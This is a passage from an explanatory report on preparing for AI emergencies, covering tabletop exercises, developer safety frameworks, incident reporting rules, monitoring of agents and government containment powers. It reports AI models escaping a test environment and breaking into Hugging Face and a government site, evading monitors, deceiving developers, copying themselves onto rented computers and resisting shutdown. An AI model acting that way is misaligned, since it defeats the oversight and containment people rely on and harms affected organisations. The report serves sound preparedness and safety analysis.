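The three-week limit deals with a problem that the night manager's original card doesn't have. Three weeks without the assistant would cost £63,000, and by then somebody will want to turn it back on because nothing bad has happened lately. That is little evidence that the assistant is safe, because it has been off. Step 4 could also fail if the clerks have forgotten how to book beds by telephone after a year with the assistant, so the hospital should turn it off for one planned morning every few months. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a tabletop exercise every quarter, and the hospital could hold the two together.

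### Rehearsals by agencies and central banks

The official exercises so far have mostly tested whether organisations can share information with one another.

| Exercise | Scenario | Players | What the organisers published |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7, April 2024 | A large cyberattack on financial firms and markets in every G7 country | 23 financial authorities and some private firms | A press release |
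| CISA, June 2024 | A cyber incident involving an AI system | More than 50 specialists from government and industry | Scenario materials for others to use |
| CISA, September 2024 | A cyber incident involving AI at a financial firm | AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and officials | Scenario materials, and later the playbook |
| G7, 18 May 2026 | A large cyberattack across all G7 countries | Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities | A press release |
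| G7, announced October 2026 | Attacks that use advanced AI | Finance ministries and central banks, perhaps with private banks | No date or scenario |

CISA ran its two tabletops with industry partners and foreign governments. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, one aim was to examine how companies handle an AI incident that unfolds in several stages. The players in the second exercise worked with a draft of the playbook, so they could point out what was missing before CISA published it. The agency has not released an account of what went wrong in either exercise, so outsiders can't tell which parts of the playbook came from a failure.

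The G7's Cyber Expert Group, through which financial authorities coordinate their work on cybersecurity, runs the G7's exercises. The May 2026 exercise tested improvements identified in earlier exercises, according to the group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026). The group does not name the improvements, say whether they worked, or mention AI in describing the scenario. It has also adopted a long-term strategy to hold exercises more often. Private firms took part in the 2024 exercise, according to Banque de France's *G7 Cyber Expert Group conducts cross-border coordination exercise*, but the list of players for 2026 names only public authorities. If no firms took part in 2026, the players had to guess how quickly a bank could disconnect or restore its systems.

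*AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish article drawing on Reuters, reports that G7 finance ministers and central bank governors decided in Bangkok to hold joint exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks. It cites Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, who spoke on 16 October. The meeting's communiqué commits them to less. In the text quoted by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*, the ministers and governors "discussed" the effect of advanced AI models on cyber risk in finance and ways to strengthen their collective preparedness. The Italian agency judged that this only partly confirmed earlier reports of tabletop exercises.

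Katayama is a participant and had little reason to invent the plan, so the exercises will probably happen. But officials had set no date when EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) appeared the next day. There is no sign that any exercise had taken place by early December. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports that the organisers may invite private banks, depending on the scenario, and that Japan's finance ministry expects to use the results to revise its security procedures.

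The intrusions at South Korean financial firms suggest that such an exercise should measure how long a warning from one bank takes to reach the others. Players seated around one table would not notice this delay. If seven countries pass a warning along a chain and each takes four hours to approve it, the seventh hears after 24 hours, whereas all of them would hear after four if the first were allowed to send it to everyone at once.

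A FedScoop commentary, *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), argues that partners in joint exercises in the United States should agree beforehand on what success means, because one team may count an alert as a success while another expects somebody to have stopped the attack. It gives the example of an analyst who spots a stolen password being used but doesn't know who can approve disabling the account.

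### AI developers' frameworks

AI developers have written a different kind of plan for their own models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, describes these plans as protocols for keeping the models' risks at an acceptable level. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and by 2025 twelve developers had published such plans. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* compares those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and finds that all three have much the same structure.

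Each framework is an action plan triggered by a test result showing that a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon or break into computers. The plan then requires the company to add safeguards before going further. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, and that at first only trusted testers would get the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities. The trigger had some value, since it delayed part of a product shortly before a planned stock market flotation.

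These triggers work on a scale of weeks, and the company that decides whether one has been met is also the one that would lose money by acting on it. Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, its governance bodies review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). A committee is a reasonable way to decide about a release, but it would be far too slow if an agent were already breaking into somebody's computers.

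In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that every major developer had disclosed recent cyber incidents, and that OpenAI paused some of its work in August. A framework that focuses on what a company must do before releasing a model gives little help with an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because the harm came during testing.

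OpenAI then rewrote its incident procedure. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI system now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Like the hospital's rule about the porter who does not come back, the procedure requires the safe step if nobody can settle the question in time, which removes the temptation to keep investigating while an agent carries on.

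Thirty minutes is about how long the average criminal in CrowdStrike's figures takes to move from one computer to the next, so whether it is short enough depends on how early the alarm comes. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, which would leave plenty of time. But the company worked this out afterwards, when it knew what to look for. A fairer test would mix the records of that incident with thousands of ordinary ones and give them all to staff who do not know which is which. OpenAI eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to happen without a human.

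Anthropic has published results from a test of this sort, in a report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Axios reports that the company ran its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitor never caught 20 of them and caught 8 every time. It must have caught the other 12 between one and nine times out of ten, so in a single run it would catch on average between 23% and 47% of the attacks:

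(8 + 12 × 0.1) / 40 = 23%, and (8 + 12 × 0.9) / 40 = 47%

The 50% success rate that Axios gives for the monitor therefore counts an attack as caught if the monitor caught it at least once in ten runs, but it may get only one chance to catch a real attack. The simulated attacks may also have been harder to catch than most real sabotage. METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. Few other organisations have published such unflattering results, and other developers can learn more from these results than from any press release in the table above.

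Software companies have begun to sell ordinary customers ways to stop AI agents. Salesforce's MuleSoft offers an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one agent or a whole company's account, and that blocks the passwords and keys the agent needs. The hospital could use something similar to shut off its assistant. Salesforce says the stop order holds even if an agent tries to get around it, but the technician should test this in a drill before anyone relies on it.

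### Rehearsing the response or the reaction

Anthropic's 2025 policy required exercises for incidents, as the Future of Life Institute's *Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) notes. The policy's scenarios were pausing a model's training, dealing with the theft of a model, and responding to a serious method of bypassing a released model's safeguards. Anthropic has since revised the policy. OpenAI promised regular safety drills when it published its first framework in December 2023. Neither company seems to have published what its exercises found.

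In October 2026, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that senior executives at both companies and others were privately working through what would follow a catastrophe caused by AI. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company "conducts preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios, and added that it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

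The planning that Curi describes is mostly about politics. The companies expect a furious public and a Congress that knows little about AI, and they are hurrying to brief its members now to influence the laws that follow. Some of this is legitimate, because legislators write better laws if somebody has explained the technology to them before an emergency, and any company needs to know what it will tell the public. But the companies have a commercial interest in what those laws contain, and briefing Congress does not help restore a town's water supply.

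The two kinds of rehearsal differ in what counts as failure. A company fails a rehearsal of the response if it takes six hours to stop its agents or cannot tell which customers they have harmed, and it fails a rehearsal of the reaction if the hearings go badly. OpenAI does not specify in its statement which kind its exercises are, and they may well include both.

OpenAI's slow warning to Services Australia shows that, in the summer of 2026, the company most needed to rehearse warning other organisations. It could do this cheaply. An evaluator picks an organisation at random, tells the staff that an agent has broken into its website, and times how long they take to reach someone there who can act on the news. If the exercise uses a real hospital, the hospital should agree first, and it would learn whether anyone answers its security number at night.

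### How many organisations have a plan

In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that hospitals, waterworks and other essential services had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell the defences they recommend, but official figures lend the warning some support. The overall share of British businesses with a formal response plan is low, and it varies widely by size. In the government's 2024 survey, 55% of medium-sized businesses and 73% of large ones had a plan, so a typical hospital supplier is much less likely to have one than the hospital's bank.

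Those figures count plans for any cyber incident, and many of the plans may never have been used or rehearsed. There seem to be no official figures on how many organisations have a plan for a failure of their own AI systems. Brennen says few are prepared but gives no number. A 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority suggests indirectly that such plans are needed. Three-quarters of the firms were already using AI, and 46% said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, often because another company had supplied them. These firms would need the most time to explain a failure, so they have the most use for a plan that covers the weeks before they can.

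Surveys that cover only whether a plan exists tend to make respondents look better prepared than they are. The British government could also ask in its own surveys when organisations last practised working without their most important AI system, and how long it took them to switch it off.

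## How governments plan for AI emergencies

The plans in the previous section each cover a single organisation. If an AI-enabled attack disabled thirty hospitals on the same night, a government would have to decide which to help first, and perhaps whether to order a data centre to shut down. Few governments seem to have a plan for AI emergencies, so most would have to start from plans they wrote for ordinary cyberattacks or natural disasters.

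### The American plan

The US government's plan for large cyberattacks dates from 2016. A draft revision, CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), divides the federal work among lead agencies. CISA helps victims protect and repair their systems, the Department of Justice and the FBI pursue the attackers, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence. A private victim leads its own response. An American hospital like the one in the example would still depend on its night manager's card, and CISA's technicians would come only if asked.

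A six-level scale determines how far the agencies coordinate. The table's description of level 5 comes from CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023), and the others come from AMU Edge's summary, *White House releases new Cyber Incident Severity Schema*. The full definitions also cover harm to national security, the economy and civil liberties.

| Level | Expected effect | Response under the draft plan |
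|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of consequence | None |
| 1 | Unlikely to affect public health or safety | None |
| 2 | May affect public health or safety | Agencies use some of the plan's arrangements |
| 3 | Likely to have a demonstrable effect | Agencies normally use all of them, and may form a joint group to run the response |
| 4 | Likely to have a significant effect | As for level 3 |
| 5 | Imminent threat to critical services on a wide scale, the stability of the government or people's lives | As for level 3 |

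Two careful officials could disagree about whether losing the hospital's computers may harm patients, which is level 2, or probably will, which is level 3. The numbers can also confuse people because level 1 is the worst on the federal scale for disasters, which *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Annexes* compares with this scale. If an attack also cuts off the electricity, an official who hears "level 1" will have to ask which scale the speaker means.

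The draft plan covers events on a computer network that endanger computers, the information on them or the equipment they control. This includes an AI agent breaking into a government website, whether or not anybody told it to. The plan does not cover a chatbot helping somebody make a poison, and it leaves physical consequences, such as a failed water supply, to other plans.

In its *NCIRP 2024 Fact Sheet* (2023), CISA promised a final revision of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan by the end of 2024. Public comments closed on 14 February 2025, according to CISA's web page *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*. The agency does not seem to have published a final version, so the 2016 plan still stands. In July 2025 the Trump administration asked officials in its AI Action Plan to add AI systems to CISA's incident playbooks, which is a smaller task than revising the plan.

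The White House has since taken on more of the AI security work itself. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 it was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, while members of Congress criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc". In September it unveiled a "super intelligence" executive order and an accord with the industry, at an event where the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The White House's AI task force does not include CISA, which would lead the technical help in a cyber emergency. Experts say that without CISA the group could struggle to work with the operators of critical infrastructure (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

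Some secrecy is reasonable because attackers can read published plans too. But hospitals and power companies can't rehearse their part in measures they don't know about.

### Britain's capability assessment

In July 2025 the British government published a Resilience Action Plan, which adds a National Capabilities Assessment to the risk ranking described earlier. In this assessment, officials test whether the government could respond. The 2026 assessment covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities, and for the first time a red team challenged the results, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The Cabinet Office led it with help from the Government Office for Science.

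Because the government classes AI as a chronic risk, Mengesha and colleagues call this assessment Britain's only current way of preparing for a sudden AI emergency. That is probably too strong, since the plans for cyberattacks would also apply if the attacker used AI. They argue more persuasively that no official body is responsible for working out which capabilities an AI emergency would require across all departments. In June 2026, the Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030, but they describe possible futures and not what officials should be able to do in them.

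### China's four phases

China's Emergency Response Law, which dates from 2007, splits emergency work into four phases: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and rebuilding. The American cycle also has four phases, but it separates mitigation from preparedness and doesn't give monitoring its own phase. A separate monitoring phase suits AI incidents, which people may not notice for weeks.

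A Chinese standards committee, TC260, has applied the four phases to generative AI. It issued guidelines in September 2025, after a draft the previous December, that sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. The incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with a model. Under the guidelines, companies that offer AI services should prepare before an emergency, continuously monitor their models' inputs and outputs, act quickly when something goes wrong, and assess their response afterwards (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

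The guidelines are not legally binding. China's binding rules mostly cover illegal content and ordinary security, and Zhang and colleagues think these rules do not yet address catastrophes. However, the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as something to monitor.

China's early warning process had a mild test in early 2026, when companies and local governments there rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. China's cyber emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. The process worked roughly as the law intends, but this was an easy case because the regulators knew who was using the software and could order them to stop.

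### Duties to report

Governments often depend on AI developers to tell them about an incident. The EU, California and New York legally require developers to do so, and the EU also has a voluntary code that developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days for other serious incidents |
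| EU code of practice | Developers that have signed it | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services or, if lives are in danger, a suitable authority such as the police | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
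| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The state government | 72 hours |

California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's will apply from January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues give 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, and Article 73's duty would have little effect while those rules were on hold.

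Most of these deadlines are too long to help while an attack is spreading, though reports that arrive after 15 days can still help other companies avoid the same failure. China requires much faster reports of serious network incidents, and since November 2025 operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to file them.

The Medicare break-in exposes two further gaps. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurt nobody would probably not count. If the EU code had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the breach within five days of finding it on 12 August. That deadline would have passed 24 days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, but the report would have gone to Brussels,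 not to the agency. None of the four rules sets a deadline for a developer to warn the organisation its system has attacked, although that warning is the most likely to limit the damage.

Mengesha and colleagues add that a reporting duty is useful only if the recipient can trace the incident, contain it and repair the damage. California made a good choice of recipient in its Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires and staffs a warning centre day and night.

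### When an AI system escapes control

No government has yet had to manage a large-scale loss of control over AI. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, RAND researchers Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. They examine how people would detect such an incident, decide that it was an emergency and contain it.

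Governments might struggle to detect an AI emergency because they have no agreed list of warning signs. They rely on developers' own pre-release tests and monitoring, and outsiders check little of either. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. If a developer has published a model for anyone to download, people can alter it without the developer knowing.

The researchers also found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should set off an emergency response. Some companies have improved on this since July 2025, but a rule like OpenAI's 30-minute limit covers when a company should pause its own agent, not when a government should step in. A government could use a trigger that two officials would judge the same way, such as "an AI system is running on computers that nobody authorised it to use, and its developer has failed to stop it within an hour".

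Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and similar containment tools essential but possibly insufficient, especially if the AI system has gained control of significant resources before anybody notices. They want developers to prepare fast containment measures and practise deciding when to use them. They also recommend that governments consider compulsory incident reports, protect employees who raise the alarm, and track the computing power that large models need. These are sensible first steps, and most would also help with an ordinary cyberattack.

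### Testing capabilities against scenarios

In their August 2026 pilot of capability-based planning, Mengesha and colleagues at RAND compared four kinds of AI emergency: loss of control, the use of AI to concentrate power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. They used three yes-or-no questions to produce eight scenarios for each kind. For cyberattacks, the questions were whether somebody intended the harm, whether only a few people had the AI capability, and whether the AI acted without a human's approval. Eight scenarios for each of the four kinds would make 32, but the researchers say their full table covers 28.

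They defined a capability as an action that a government can take on a particular target, such as "contain" and "deployed models". This gave 65 capabilities. To rate a capability in a scenario, they first applied three yes-or-no tests, which they call gates:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

They then scored the capability's effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3. They applied several decision rules instead of adding the scores, because a total could hide very harmful side effects behind high effectiveness. One rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without doing severe harm. Another counts only those in which it changes the course of the crisis.

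Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under most rules. If they did so under every rule, a government could start on coordination before its ministers had agreed how much risk to accept. But under the rule that counts only decisive measures, mobilising institutions scored 0.04, meaning it was decisive in 4% of scenarios. Containing deployed models scored highest under that rule, at 0.32. Coordination therefore seems to help a little in almost every scenario, while containment helps a great deal but in fewer scenarios.

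The loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once. If a response requires all 12, and each has a 90% chance of working independently of the others, the response has about a 28% chance of working (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). Improving one capability to 100% would raise this only to 31%. Loss of control was also the hardest emergency to improvise for. In 62% of the combinations of a capability and a loss-of-control scenario, the scenario required something that a government could not put together in time, compared with 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks.

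These numbers are weak evidence. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. With 28 scenarios, a score of 0.04 represents just one, so one changed rating could double the score for mobilising institutions. Two features of the method also push the results in the directions reported. Most of the decision rules require a capability to be at least partly effective, so some agreement between them is built in. A capability also counts as necessary if other necessary measures depend on it, which makes every early step in a chain indispensable.

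A pilot this small can show that the method is workable and produces a ranking that other people can check and dispute. It is too small to guide government funding decisions, and Mengesha and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Their most practical recommendation, which depends little on the ratings, is that governments should now name a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis and check whether it has working contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators.

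### Circuit breakers and escalation

Containing deployed models could mean switching off one program or shutting down a national network. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that the right method depends on whether the AI is working against the people trying to stop it.

In an accident, trading programs from several companies might, for example, react to one another faster than anyone can follow. Breaking the connection between them stops the problem, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that act automatically at a preset threshold and that people can quickly reset. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the main share index falls 7% in a day, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when their readings become unsafe.

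A badly designed circuit breaker can worsen a sell-off. China introduced trading halts on 4 January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they had closed the market early on two of the first four trading days. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the next halt.

A hostile system would adapt to the response and might resume if somebody reset the circuit breaker. For such a system, Gruetzemacher proposes a series of increasingly severe steps. Officials would authorise each one deliberately, with more drastic steps requiring approval from a higher level of government, and keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. The mildest steps affect at most a single data centre. The next restrict networks or computing across a wider area. The most severe shut down critical infrastructure such as electricity, and he reserves them for cases where people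 are about to lose control permanently.

Such a shutdown would do enormous damage, because food deliveries, water and hospitals all depend on electricity. In August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Most of them had it back within two days, but the researchers Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone. A deliberate shutdown could last much longer, because officials would have to check that the AI system was gone before they restored power.

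Gruetzemacher suggests taking a step when the damage from the incident would roughly match the damage from the step. The cost-loss rule also accounts for the probability that the threat is real and the probability that the step works. Suppose that closing a region's data centres for three days would cost £3 billion and, if it worked, would prevent £60 billion of damage. If it works half the time, it is worth doing when the probability of a real threat is above £3 billion / (0.5 × £60 billion), or 10%. If a power shutdown would cost £50 billion to prevent the same £60 billion of damage and was certain to work, the threshold would be 83%. Gruetzemacher wants near-certainty before the most drastic steps, and the formula supports this when a step would cause almost as much damage as the incident.

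At the start of an incident, officials may not know whether they face an accident or a hostile system. The two-part scheme includes no method for finding out, as Gruetzemacher acknowledges. Officials could begin with a step that suits both cases, such as isolating the system until somebody has checked it. This would sometimes prolong an accident, but it would avoid giving a hostile system another chance to act.

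He also wants a breaker to disconnect by default if it is damaged or tampered with. That would be right for the hospital's AI assistant, since clerks can book beds by telephone, but it would be dangerous for the electricity grid.

Governments can make a shutdown less harmful by building up reserves of food, medicine and backup power in advance. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will then be more willing to order a shutdown when they must, just as the hospital can use its red switch sooner if it can reconnect quickly. The reserves would also be useful in a flood or a war, so they are worth having even if no AI ever escapes control.

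### A new plan or an annex

FEMA's usual advice would be to keep one base plan and add an annex for AI. In an AI emergency, as in a flood, officials would have to treat casualties, inform the public and share out scarce help. The draft cyber plan already uses FEMA's Incident Command System. With a separate AI plan, responders would have to learn a second chain of command for an event they may never see, and they would probably rehearse it less than the base plan.

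One argument for a separate plan is that existing plans give AI developers no clear role. A developer may be the only organisation able to stop its model or explain its records, but the draft cyber plan lets outsiders join the main coordinating group only in limited circumstances. The pilot also provides weak evidence that existing institutions would cope much better with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats than with loss of control.

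An annex could answer these objections without creating a second chain of command. It would list the developers' emergency contacts, state what each developer must provide within the first hour, and cover loss of control in the most detail. The annex would work only if somebody kept the base plan up to date, which has been a problem in Washington.

### Who declares the emergency

A developer will often be the first to know about an incident, but it has the most to lose by announcing it. Government officials have less reason to stay silent but may hear much later. In the American draft, the homeland security secretary can declare a significant cyber incident after consulting the National Cyber Director. The declaration lets CISA draw on a special response fund if other resources are insufficient. The director, Sean Cairncross, is leaving the government after clashing with other officials over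 AI security (Geller, 2026, *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*). The plan should name a deputy for the consultation.

Declaring an emergency achieves little if nobody knows what to do next. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented computers. Somebody would have to detect it, one agency would have to take charge, and that agency would need legal powers to make the computers' owner cooperate. If the computers were abroad, it would also need another government's help. Officials can plan for each of these steps now, without knowing whether such an incident will ever happen.

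A government could let developers, outside evaluators and agencies all report suspected emergencies to a single duty officer. That officer could order short, reversible steps at once, but a minister would have to approve anything longer.

### Emergency powers and their abuse

The steps that might contain a dangerous AI system would also help a government that wanted to silence its opponents. Access Now, a digital-rights group, counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many of them during protests, elections or conflicts. A law that let a president take over AI companies in an emergency could also give one person control of the most capable systems, which is close to the concentration of power that the capability pilot lists as one of its four threats.

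The American president already has broad emergency powers. Under the Communications Act of 1934, the president can close or take control of wire communications in a war or under threat of one, though lawyers dispute how much of the internet this covers. Congress can vote to end a national emergency, but the president can veto that decision, and presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979.

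British ministers can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if an event threatens serious harm, including by disrupting communications, money or health services. The regulations must be necessary and proportionate. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. No government has used these powers, and ministers relied on other laws during Covid-19.

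In a 2022 comparison of countries' emergency constitutions, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. The result surprised them, and they thought the most likely explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to extend their power. Other differences between countries might explain the result, but it does not support the idea that broader powers save lives.

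A government facing a fast-moving AI incident without a prepared law would probably stretch an old one or act illegally. A narrow law written before an emergency seems safer. It could list the permitted steps, such as ordering a data centre to isolate a named system, and make each order expire within days unless a court or parliament renewed it. It should bar officials from using any system they seize and require them to publish every order afterwards.

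### Does planning for response weaken prevention?

Zhang and colleagues compare their subject to fire safety and say they care more about fire-resistant buildings than fire escapes. They want China to require developers to test for dangerous abilities and commit to safeguards in advance. Both measures belong to the first two of China's four phases. Gruetzemacher thinks research on AI risk has focused almost entirely on prevention and neglected response.

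Some people worry that a response plan will make developers and regulators less careful, as the Alaskan oil-spill plan did. The standard example is the car seat belt. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers in safer cars take more risks, cancelling out the benefit. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested this in 2003 using American seat-belt laws, and found that wearing belts saved lives, with no significant sign of more dangerous driving. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a careless driver may die in the crash, while a developer may escape most of the harm it causes.

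In the hospital example, a response plan should only modestly reduce the value of prevention, provided the organisation bears its own losses. If an attack costs £40 million, halving its yearly chance from 2% to 1% saves an average of £400,000 a year. If a good response plan cuts the cost of an attack to £30 million, the same prevention saves £300,000 a year, so it is still worth buying at, say, £200,000. A government can limit the danger that response planning weakens prevention by keeping separate budgets for prevention and response, and by refusing to accept a response plan as a reason to relax a developer's safeguards.

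Competition between AI companies has so far threatened prevention more visibly than response planning has. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate in February 2026, arguing that one company could not solve the problem alone, and that eight of the twenty companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks had not done so. They conclude that governments should turn such promises into law. Until then, governments have more reason to prepare for the incidents the promises were meant to prevent.
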